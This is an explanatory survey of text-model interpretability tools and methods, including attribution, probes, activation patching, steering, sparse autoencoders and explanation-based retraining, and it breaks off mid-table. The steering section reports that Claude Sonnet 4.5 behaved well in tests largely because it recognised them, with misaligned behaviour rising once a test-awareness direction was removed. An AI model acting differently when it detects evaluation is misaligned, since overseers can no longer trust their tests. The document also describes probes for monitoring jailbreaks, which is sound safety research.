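The concept pipeline looks for patterns that recur in the activations across many texts. Hugging Face's *Interpreto* (2026) illustrates the idea with an imaginary classifier that reads short biographies and predicts whether the person is a nurse or a surgeon. The classifier might rely on concepts such as "care", "surgery" and "masculine". Given "He helps after surgery", it detects all three, and two of them point to surgeon. An attribution map could highlight "He", but only the analysis of many biographies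 would show that the model uses gender generally. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The developer splits the model at a chosen layer and runs a set of texts through the first part, saving the activations.
2. An algorithm finds recurring patterns in the activations. Interpreto offers 15 ways to do this, from treating each neuron as a concept to training a sparse autoencoder.
3. The developer gives each pattern a name, by listing the words or texts that activate it most or by asking another language model for a label.
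4. The software uses gradients to estimate how much each concept contributes to the output.

Poché and colleagues demonstrate the first three steps on Qwen3-0.6B, a small chatbot, using 100 news items and asking for 20 concepts. The run took under three minutes on a consumer graphics card, whereas a large sparse autoencoder can take hours. The first ten labels were not very informative, and four of them were hard to tell apart: "Proper Noun Indicators", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity Names" and "Entity References". The labels also depend heavily on the instructions given to the labelling model. When a concept makes no sense, the problem may be in the language model, the patterns the algorithm found or the label, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good way to tell which.

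The pipeline finds concepts without the developer specifying them. A developer who already has a concept in mind, such as complaints about food, would want a probe. The paper lists probes and concept activation vectors (the directions that TCAV uses in LIT) as planned additions, and Hugging Face described probing as "in progress" in January 2026. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *interpreto*, lists version 0.4.20, updated on 20 March 2026. That version's description, Interpreto's *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, lists no probes and still has concept activation vectors under future work. Tracing outputs to training examples is outside the library's scope, and the description refers users to a separate package, Influenciae.

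### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Users need a way to choose between the many methods available. Judging an explanation by eye tests only whether it is plausible. Suppose a classifier calls every review of more than five words "positive". Deleting any single word from the nine-word soup review changes almost nothing, so every score should be close to zero. But if the display scales its colours to the highest score, the word with that score will appear in the darkest shade, however small the score is. If that word is "lovely", the highlighting will be plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier uses only the review's length.

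Interpreto includes *deletion* and *insertion* tests, which check the ranking of words against the model's behaviour. A deletion test removes words one at a time, highest score first, and runs the model after each removal until no text is left. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should change early. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the words back in the same order, and a faithful ranking should restore the original prediction quickly. The software plots the results of each test as a curve and summarises them by the area under it.

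For the length-based classifier, a deletion test would show no change until four words had been deleted, whatever the order, so the attribution ranking would do no better than a random one. Comparing the two curves would reveal the problem even if nobody suspected that length was the cause.

The tests also have weaknesses. They depend only on the order of the scores, so they cannot distinguish the 6 and 6 from the 3 and 3 in the multiplication example. Removing words produces texts such as "The soup was cold but the was", and the prediction may change because the sentence is broken. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add in *CafGa* that testing a perturbation method by perturbation is partly circular, since the same kind of deletion both produces the scores and tests them. Poché and colleagues recommend comparing several methods and confirming any finding with separate experiments, such as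 editing the inputs.

### A bug that the highlighting did not reveal

Poché and colleagues describe an imaginary developer debugging a classifier that labels texts with emotions. The developer copies a few lines of code from Interpreto's online gallery and runs KernelSHAP. The highlighted words look reasonable, yet several predictions are wrong.

The developer then switches to the concept pipeline and examines which concepts matter for each emotion. The results suggest that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, so the developer checks the data for those two classes and finds the cause, a clerical error. Classifiers store emotions as numbers, and the data sources number them differently. For example, one file might use 0 for sadness and 4 for fear, and another the reverse.

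The highlighting may have been entirely faithful. A model can respond to the right words and still give the wrong answer if the class number it outputs is matched to the wrong emotion. Attribution shows which words affected a class, so it cannot show that the class has the wrong name. The concept analysis narrowed the search to two emotions, but the developer found the error by inspecting the data.

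The developer makes the repair outside Interpreto. If the mismatch is only in the code that translates the model's numbers into names, correcting that code is enough. If the training data combined both numbering schemes, the developer has to renumber the labels and retrain the model, which changes its weights. Interpreto can then produce new explanations for the repaired model, but it doesn't record what the developer changed or why. This scenario shows how the tools fit together, but it isn't evidence that they shorten the search, since a table of the classifier's mistakes might have pointed to fear and sadness just as quickly.

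### Regrouping the text in CafGa

Interpreto lets users choose whether to score tokens, words or sentences, but the meaningful unit in a text is often a phrase. CafGa, a tool from ETH Zurich, gives users more influence over the explanation by letting them combine any words into a group that receives a single score.

The user enters a prompt and a rule for reading the answer, such as whether it contains "no". CafGa removes random combinations of word groups, asks the model for ten responses to each shortened text, and records how often the rule holds. KernelSHAP turns these results into a score for each group. The full procedure allows up to 2,048 shortened texts plus two per group, which can require over 20,000 requests, so the interactive version tests only as many texts as fit the time limit. Larger groups make the estimate quicker but can hide which words inside them matter.

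Boyle and colleagues demonstrate CafGa on a restaurant recommendation. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer loves beef but won't eat it raw. GPT-4o mini correctly advises against the restaurant, and a developer wants to know whether it did so for the right reason. When CafGa scores whole sentences, the two relevant ones stand out, but each also contains other information. The developer separates phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" into their own groups and reruns the analysis. These phrases receive high scores, and the fidelity score, which CafGa calculates from the deletion and insertion curves, rises from 0.77 to 0.96. Some of that improvement is expected, because smaller groups let the test remove the decisive words without the rest of the sentence.

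CafGa displays the curves so that users can notice when their grouping fits their own theory better than it fits the model's behaviour. Users can change the scores only by changing the units and letting the software recalculate.

In the user study, ten people made explanations for tasks including review sentiment, faulty prompts and questions that require several facts. The six with machine learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 5.0 out of 7 on average, and the four novices rated it at 3.0. But the novices rated the tool's help in understanding the model slightly higher than the experienced users did, at 6.3 against 5.8.

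Four other people, all working in AI, then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods: PartitionSHAP and MExGen, which starts with large units and subdivides the most important one. For each of ten texts, they chose the most helpful of three explanations. They preferred the one made by a person in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. People's explanations did best on questions that combine several facts, where they were chosen 75% of the time. On faulty prompts, they tied with PartitionSHAP's at 50% each.

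These results come from four raters and about 40 judgements. The raters chose what seemed most helpful to them, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. They may prefer highlighting that follows the phrases they would have marked. The study did not test whether the preferred explanations helped anyone find more faults or repair a prompt.

Regrouping corrects only the explanation. Separating "signature and only dish" from the rest of the sentence makes the display more precise, but GPT-4o mini will still give the next customer the same answer. If the analysis had shown that the model ignored the raw meat, the developer would still have had to rewrite the prompt or train the model elsewhere.

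## Tools for reading and changing activations: TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene and Neuronpedia

Attribution libraries mostly explain an answer by scoring the input words. The free Python libraries TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene let a developer read the activations between the input and the answer, and replace them while the model runs. Neuronpedia is a website that offers some of these functions to people who don't write code, along with a catalogue of features that researchers have already extracted.

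### Capturing and replacing activations with hooks

A *forward pass* is one run of a text through all the model's layers. A *hook* is a function that a developer attaches to a chosen point in the forward pass, such as the output of layer 6. When the calculation reaches that point, the software passes the activations to the hook before continuing. The hook can save a copy of them or return different values, which the later layers then use.

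GPT-2 small, an early open model, has 12 layers and keeps 768 numbers per token between them. If the soup review followed by "Sentiment:" comes to 12 tokens, a hook at the output of layer 6 receives a grid of 12 × 768 numbers. To test whether the activations at "lovely" matter, the developer could write a two-line function that sets that token's 768 numbers to zero. The model then finishes its calculation and gives a new probability for "positive". The weights don't change, so removing the hook restores the old answer.

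### How the three libraries differ

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. On the project page, he recalls that there was excellent software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals.

Early versions of TransformerLens contained a rewritten copy of each supported model, so the same code worked on all of them. But adding each new type of model took a lot of effort, and the copy could differ from the original. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the replacement, released in April 2026, which loads the original model from Hugging Face and uses an adapter to attach hooks with standard names. It launched with 48 model architectures, up from about two dozen when version 2.0 was released, and covers more than 9,000 models. An engineer can therefore reuse most of the code written for a Llama model on a Qwen model.

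nnsight, developed by a group based at Northeastern University, works with any PyTorch model and needs no adapter, but the developer has to use each model's own names for its parts. Its main attraction is remote access. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, keeps large open models running on its servers. The developer writes an intervention as if the model were local, nnsight sends it to the server, and the server returns the values that the developer asked to save. This matters for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which few university groups can run themselves.

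pyvene comes from Stanford. The developer describes an intervention as a set of options: the layer, the component, the token positions and the operation. The new activations can come from another text or from a formula whose numbers pyvene can train, and the developer can save the result and share it. Open Skill Index's *Skillshub transformer-lens*, a short usage guide, recommends the tools along the same lines, with nnsight for very large models and pyvene for causal interventions.

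| | TransformerLens | nnsight | pyvene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 9,000, through adapters | Any PyTorch model | Any PyTorch model |
| Names of hook points | The same for every model | Each model's own | Standard names for common models |
| Large models | On the user's own hardware | Remotely, through NDIF | Usually on the user's own hardware |
| Trainable interventions | The user writes them in PyTorch | The user writes them in PyTorch | Built in |

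### Training and checking a probe

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the model represents complaints about food separately from overall sentiment. The engineer labels 1,000 reviews by whether they contain such a complaint and uses a hook to save each review's activations at one layer. Engineers often use the activations at the last token, because attention can bring in information from all the earlier words.

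Each review now has a list of 768 numbers, h, and a label. The usual probe is a *logistic regression*, which calculates the probability of a complaint as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Training on 800 of the reviews finds the values of w and b that make the correct labels most probable. The 768 numbers in w also form a direction in the activations, which the engineer can later use for steering.

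High accuracy on the 800 training reviews is very weak evidence that the probe works. A linear classifier with 768 weights and a constant can almost always separate 769 reviews perfectly, even if the labels are random. The engineer therefore tests the probe on the remaining 200 reviews, and preferably also on text from other sources, such as hotel reviews.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes that detect harmful requests to the chatbot Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, including *jailbreaks* (instructions designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) and harmless tasks that look harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks. Linear probes were still nearly perfect. The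 researchers had not expected such a simple method to do so well, and suggested it as a way to monitor models in use with little computation.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. Suppose a probe labels every word in a review as part of a complaint or not. For the control task, the engineer gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "soup" is always A and "waiter" always B, and trains an identical probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can learn them only word by word. If the first probe scores 92% on complaints and the second scores 88% on the control task, most of the first probe's success could be memorisation. A control score of 55% would make the same 92% far more convincing. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*, which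 tends to be lower for more complex probes.

For labels that apply to a whole review, a simpler check is to train the same classifier on word counts. If it does as well as the probe, the activations may hold nothing beyond which words the review contains.

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present in the activations. For example, a model's activations may well encode whether a reviewer uses British or American spelling, because the spelling helps predict the next word in ordinary text, yet it might have no effect on whether the model answers "positive". The probe's training never involves the model's answer, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property to produce that answer.

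### Testing use with activation patching

In *activation patching*, an engineer copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. The engineer needs two texts that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, such as the soup review and a version in which the waiter was "rude" instead of "lovely".

The engineer first runs the "lovely" review and saves its activations. The engineer then runs the "rude" review with a hook that replaces the activations at one position and layer with the saved ones. As a measure, researchers often subtract the model's score for "negative" from its score for "positive". Suppose this is +2 for "lovely", −3 for "rude" and +1 for the patched run. The patch has then restored

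(1 − (−3)) / (2 − (−3)) = 4/5

or 80% of the difference. Repeating the test for every layer and position gives a grid. Patches at the word "rude" might work in the early layers and patches at the final token in the later ones, which would show roughly where the model moves the information.

Copying activations from the "lovely" run into the "rude" run tests whether they are enough to produce the "lovely" run's answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the model needs the activations being replaced to give that answer. The results can differ when other activations carry the same information.

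Patching all 768 numbers carries over everything that differs between the two words, including any difference in tone or length. To test the complaint probe, the engineer would patch only along its direction w. A failed patch is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, because later parts of the network can compensate for the change and make its effect smaller than the component's normal effect. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, lists this *self-repair* as an obstacle.

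### Steering

Patching uses the activations of one particular text, while steering applies the same direction to any text. To make the sentiment model give more weight to bad food, the engineer can average the activations for reviews that complain about food, subtract the average for reviews that praise it, and call the difference v. A hook then changes the activations at every token:

h′ = h + αv

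The engineer has to find the *strength*, α, by trial. Too small a value changes nothing, and too large a value can make a chatbot repeat itself or write nonsense. To remove a direction instead, the engineer scales v to length 1 and subtracts the activations' component along it: h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The most consequential example in these sources is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Google DeepMind reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Such results are hard to interpret because steering might also cause misbehaviour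 as a side effect.

Steering corrects a model at inference, and the new behaviour lasts only while the hook is attached. The hook also affects every text the model processes. A direction that lowers the rating of reviews that mention cold soup might also lower the rating of reviews that praise a cold beer, so the engineer has to test for this separately.

### How sparse autoencoders find and label features

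A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation list h into a much longer list of feature values f, none of them negative, and the decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, ĥ. In the standard design, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, makes every active feature costly, and λ sets how costly.

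An example with two activations and two features shows the effect of the penalty. Let h be (3, 1), where the first number stands for food and the second for staff, and let each feature's direction match one of these activations. Without a penalty, the loss is lowest at feature values of 3 and 1, which reconstruct h perfectly. With λ = 0.5, it is lowest at 2.75 and 0.75. With λ = 2, it is lowest at 2 and 0, so the food feature is a third too low and the staff feature disappears from the display, although the model's activations still contain it. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

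A large SAE has too many features for people to label. The usual automatic method is to give a language model the texts in which a feature is most active, with the activation for each token, and have it write a short description. Another model then receives the description without the activations and predicts where the feature will be active in other text. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations.

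A label can score well and still be too broad. If a feature responds to "cold" only when the food should have been hot, the label "the word 'cold'" will predict it quite well, unless the test includes things that should be cold, such as beer. Smith and colleagues point out another problem, which is that averaging feature scores to judge a whole SAE gives rarely active features as much weight as those active in almost every text. A good average can therefore hide a few very active features that are hard to interpret.

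### What a Neuronpedia user can do

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, its tools are free and don't need installation or a graphics processor. The site hosts open models such as Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 3.3 70B, but users cannot examine closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.2 there.

A user can search more than 50 million features and other directions by typing a description, such as "complaints about food", to get the features with the most similar labels. They can also enter the soup review itself to see which features are most active in it. The second search is better for debugging because it doesn't depend on the labels being right.

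Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page, which shows its label, the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and how often it is active. For example, one page for a small Gemma chatbot shows a feature from a set of 16,384 at layer 12, with examples drawn from 24,576 text excerpts. Users can test the label by typing new sentences. For a feature called "bad food", they could try a review of cold soup, a review of a cold beer, and a complaint about food that doesn't mention temperature.

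To steer a model, the user picks a feature or supplies a direction, sets its strength and writes a prompt. The user can also set a seed, which fixes the random choices in the model's output, making comparisons easier to repeat. Programmers can do the same through an API.

An *attribution graph* shows how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. Neuronpedia's example shows Gemma 2 2B answering a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has the prompt's tokens at the bottom, the output at the top and features in between, and its links show estimated influence. A user can follow a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", group related features and share the result. The features come from a trained replacement for parts of the model, so a path is a hypothesis to test by steering or patching.

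Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* introduces a newer tool that lists words the model seems to be representing without writing them. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spiders" is at the top of the list. The user can swap one such concept for another and see whether the answer changes. Neuronpedia found that smaller models were easy to oversteer this way, and that making the swap in fewer layers helped.

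Neuronpedia also lets users vote for an existing explanation of a feature, write their own, and collect features in lists. A better label for "bad food" will help the next visitor, but it doesn't change the model. Steering on the site changes only the output of the model on Neuronpedia's servers. To steer the restaurant's own copy in the same way, an engineer would have to run the same open model and attach a hook with the same direction, layer and strength.

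### The dispute over features and neurons

Smith and colleagues also tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests. They expected SAEs to help on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the data and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

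The SAEs did help to find a fault in the data, which the researchers corrected before the comparison. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results at spotting accidental patterns and poor data.

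Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then gave them a lower priority. By December 2025 it was recommending that researchers choose a practical task and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but prefers a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

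SAEs had become popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued this, citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several groups revisited this claim in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

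In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. Cammarata suggests that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began with one pattern and extended to related ones, such as a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what is considered a single function.

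The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those networks on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. With a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, but the descriptions could also be used to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

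Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron's effect is easy to describe, but switching it off to make the model forget the program would probably weaken the answer about the Gospel too.

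Others have questioned how far the Goodfire results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many descriptions for a person to read to explain one token. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, for which people most need explanations, including jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

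One clear practical advantage of neurons is that they can be used without first training an SAE. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered behaviour in open models about as well as trained methods. For detecting harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which agrees with Google DeepMind's results for probes.

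Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to decompose a model completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

### Making a correction last

An engineer who is satisfied with a steering direction can sometimes build it into the model's weights. If the hook adds the same αv at every token, the engineer can get the same effect by adding αv to the constant term of that layer's feed-forward block and saving the altered file.

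pyvene also lets the engineer train an intervention instead of choosing its direction and strength by hand. *Representation fine-tuning*, or ReFT, which some of pyvene's developers introduced in 2024, freezes all the model's weights and trains a small formula that edits the activations. Its main version is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R contains a few directions, and Rh is how far the activations h extend along each one. The formula replaces those values with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. With four directions and activations of 4,096 numbers, R and W have 16,384 numbers each and b has 4, so there are 32,772 numbers to train, compared with the seven billion the whole model may have.

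The library supplies the hooks and the formula, and a companion package, pyreft, supplies a training routine. The engineer has to choose the layers, token positions and number of directions, and write or collect pairs of inputs and desired answers, such as the soup review with "negative". A note such as "food should matter more than service" is not enough, because training needs examples of the desired answers. The engineer also needs separate reviews to check that the correction works on other complaints and hasn't changed the answers about beer.

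The trained intervention is a small file that the engineer can store and send to others. It lasts longer than a steering experiment in a browser, but it still corrects the model at inference and leaves the original weights unchanged, so every branch of the restaurant chain has to load the file along with the model. To avoid this, developers can train the model using what they learn from its activations, for example by removing features during fine-tuning or using a probe's output as a reward.

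## XMD: marking words as irrelevant and retraining the classifier

LIT shows which words a classifier relies on, but its users can't mark a word as irrelevant. XMD, a program from the University of Southern California and Sony, lets them do this and then retrains the classifier. In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) present it as the first open-source system for the whole cycle of explanation-based debugging. It computes the attributions, displays them in a web browser, collects the user's clicks, updates the model's weights and offers the new version for download.

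### Clicking on words

The user supplies a text classifier in Hugging Face's format and its training data. XMD calls Captum to score every word with a gradient method, such as integrated gradients, and shows the scores in two views.

The first view shows one training example, with its true label at the top and the model's highlighted prediction below. Clicking a word opens a menu. The user chooses "remove" if the word should not count towards the label, "add" if it should count more, or "reset" to cancel.

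Lee and colleagues illustrate this with hate speech. A BERT-based classifier had learned to associate the word "muslims" with hate, so it wrongly labelled the sentence "There is a big difference between muslims and terrorists" as hateful. It also correctly gave that label to a sentence calling for all Muslims to be deported. In the second sentence, "muslims" has a score of 0.75, and the user removes it because naming a religion does not make a text hateful.

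The second view lists words by their average score across all the examples that contain them. Choosing "remove" here removes the word from all of those examples, whatever their label.

XMD shows single examples only if the model classified them correctly, because it scores words for the predicted label while the user judges them against the true label. If the two labels differed, adding importance to a word would strengthen the wrong prediction. This rule would exclude the restaurant manager's soup review, which the model classifies as positive and the manager considers negative. The manager would have to find "waiter" in the list of words or in a review that the model classifies correctly. Removing a word through the list affects every review, so "waiter" is a safer choice than "lovely", which is good evidence in reviews that praise the food.

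### Turning clicks into a loss

XMD retrains the model with explanation regularisation, which Hartmann and Sonntag describe as the dominant way to learn from highlighted words. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label. The explanation loss measures how far the model's attribution scores are from their targets, which are 0 for a removed word and 1 for an added one. λ sets the weight of the explanation loss. Lee and colleagues add the two losses, which amounts to λ = 1. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a study from the same laboratory, treats λ as a setting that the developer chooses.

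XMD can calculate the explanation loss using squared error or absolute error, averaged over the words in the text. If "waiter" has a score of 0.8 and a target of 0, squared error contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and absolute error contributes 0.8. The proportional difference is larger for small scores, with a score of 0.1 contributing 0.01 under squared error but 0.1 under absolute error. Absolute error therefore keeps pushing scores towards 0 even for words that already have little influence.

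This one word shows how the two losses trade off when λ is 1. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the task loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the total under squared error is 0.75. If retraining lowers the score of "waiter" to 0.1 and the probability of the correct label to 85%, the task loss rises to 0.16 but the total falls to 0.17. Training therefore favours the second version of the model, even though it gives the correct label a lower probability.

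Unlike in the newsgroup experiment, the rejected word stays in the text, and training adjusts the weights until the word's score falls. The change can therefore carry over to reviews that nobody marked.

The extra loss slows training. The scores change whenever the weights change, so the software has to recompute them throughout training and also work out how each weight affects them. Joshi and colleagues chose gradient × input partly because it needs only one gradient calculation per example.

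### Results with simulated feedback

Lee and colleagues used existing rationales, not users' clicks, as the feedback in their accuracy experiments. They trained BigBird, a model designed for long texts, on SST, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews. Annotators had rated the sentiment of individual phrases for an earlier project, and other researchers had used a rule to convert those ratings into the marked words that served as rationales. The experiments therefore test the loss but not whether people can spot a fault in XMD's display and click on the right word.

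The table gives the percentage of correct labels on SST and on three collections that the model had not seen in training.

| Training | SST | Amazon (products) | Yelp (restaurants) | Movies (long film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| With squared error | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| With absolute error | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

The gain on Movies is large, at 12.5 points. Lee and colleagues report one number per setting and don't say how many training runs they did or how much the results varied between runs.

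For hate speech, Lee and colleagues simulated a user who removes group names such as "black" and "muslims" everywhere. They tried both kinds of error and applied the feedback to the examples the model had got right, to those it had got wrong, or to all of them. They tested each of the six resulting versions on three unseen collections. Ten of the 18 results were better than those of the model without feedback, and eight were worse. The largest gain was 3.4 points, the largest loss was 5.2, and no version improved results on all three collections. They count this as an improvement, which seems to overstate the results.

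One possible reason is that group names help identify hate speech. An insult aimed at a religious group may be hateful when the same insult aimed at a football team is not, so the model has to use both the insult and the target to tell them apart. Users can't specify with a single click that the name should matter only in combination with other words.

The abstract gives an improvement of "up to 18%" on unfamiliar data, but the basis for this figure is unclear. The largest gain in either table of results is from 82.0 to 94.5, which is 12.5 points, or 15% of the starting accuracy. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) repeat the 18% alongside the same tables in *XMD*, the conference version of the paper. They also plot accuracy against annotation time in both versions, and the larger figure may come from that comparison, but they do not say so. The 12.5-point gain is therefore safer to quote.

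One test measured how quickly people could mark examples. Two graduate students marked 50 examples, some with XMD and some by the ordinary method, in which the annotator marks the important words without seeing a model's scores. They needed about 60 seconds per example with XMD and 110 without it. Correcting highlighting is plausibly quicker than starting from an unmarked sentence. But people who start from the model's highlighting may accept words they would not have marked themselves, and the test did not compare the quality of the marks.

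### Repeating the experiment with more runs

A number called a seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds can score almost the same on familiar text but very differently on unfamiliar text. If researchers train only one model with each method, a difference in scores may therefore come from the seeds rather than the methods.

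In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a version of BigBird on SST with 15 seeds per setting, whereas Joshi and colleagues had used three. The table compares results on Movies, all with absolute error. The last two rows use gradient × input as the attribution method, and the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Experiment | Seeds | Measure | Labels only | With explanation loss |
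|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Not stated | Accuracy | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 3 | Accuracy | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 95.5 ± 1.3 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 15 | F1 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 91.1 ± 3.4 |

F1 differs from accuracy. For each class, it combines the share of that class's reviews that the model identifies with the share of the model's answers for that class that are correct, and Ferreira and colleagues average the scores for the two classes. F1 and accuracy are usually close when the classes are of similar size, but a difference of about a point between rows is not good evidence of a real difference.

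The difference between 82.0 and 91.0 is much larger than that. The untreated model in the XMD paper was probably an unlucky run, which may account for most of the 12.5-point gain. Ferreira and colleagues got their best result with the ordinary loss by using attention weights instead of gradients. It was 93.1 ± 2.4, about two points above their untreated model. On Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews, the same version gained 0.2 to 0.7 points.

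The averages rose mainly because fewer runs went badly wrong. This could still help a developer who trains only one model, because it reduces the chance of getting a bad one. Training several models and testing them on the right kind of text would also help.

Variation between seeds also makes it hard to tell how much feedback a user should give. When Joshi and colleagues supplied rationales for a random 5% of the training examples, accuracy on Movies was 92.4. It was 86.2 with 15% of the examples, 89.8 with half and 95.5 with all of them. There is no obvious reason why marking more reviews should first hurt accuracy and then help, and the spread across three seeds is wide enough to produce this pattern by chance.

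They also estimated that half an hour of marking words improves results on unfamiliar reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling new examples. At the speeds they measured among 178 online workers, that half hour is enough to mark 16 examples, and the 24 hours are enough to label 615 new ones. The new labels were at a disadvantage because they came from different people than the original labels and may have followed slightly different standards. More runs are needed to make such a large effect from 16 examples believable.

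They also tried marking every word that appears in two published lists of emotional words, instead of using rationales for each example. Accuracy on Movies was 95.8, against 95.5 with the individual rationales. For sentiment, a ready-made word list worked about as well as marking every review, which weakens the case for XMD's clicking interface. Lists did worse on test sentences written to check particular skills, where only one of the versions with a list made fewer errors than the untreated model.

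The method looked more useful for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. F1 on an unseen dataset rose from 46.2 to 54.2 with gradient × input and squared error. These are again averages of three runs, but the gain is larger than the spread.

### Agreement with rationales and actual reliance

Suppose that the manager removes "waiter", retrains the model and finds that the highlighting has moved to "cold" and "soup". The new highlighting does not prove that the model now judges the food. Ferreira and colleagues tested this inference and found that it can fail.

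They trained models so that the scores from one attribution method matched the rationales, then examined the same models with other methods not used in training. If a model really relies more on the marked words, most of the methods should show it.

They measured agreement with AUC, which is the chance, as a percentage, that the attribution method gives a random word from the rationale a higher score than a random word outside it. Random scores would get 50, and perfect agreement is 100. The table shows the agreement on SST according to five methods, and the F1 on Movies for the same models. "Top attention" means the attention weights in the last layer. Rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers, and ALTI and DecompX use more of the network's calculations to follow each word's contribution.

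| Training | Top attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 91.0 |
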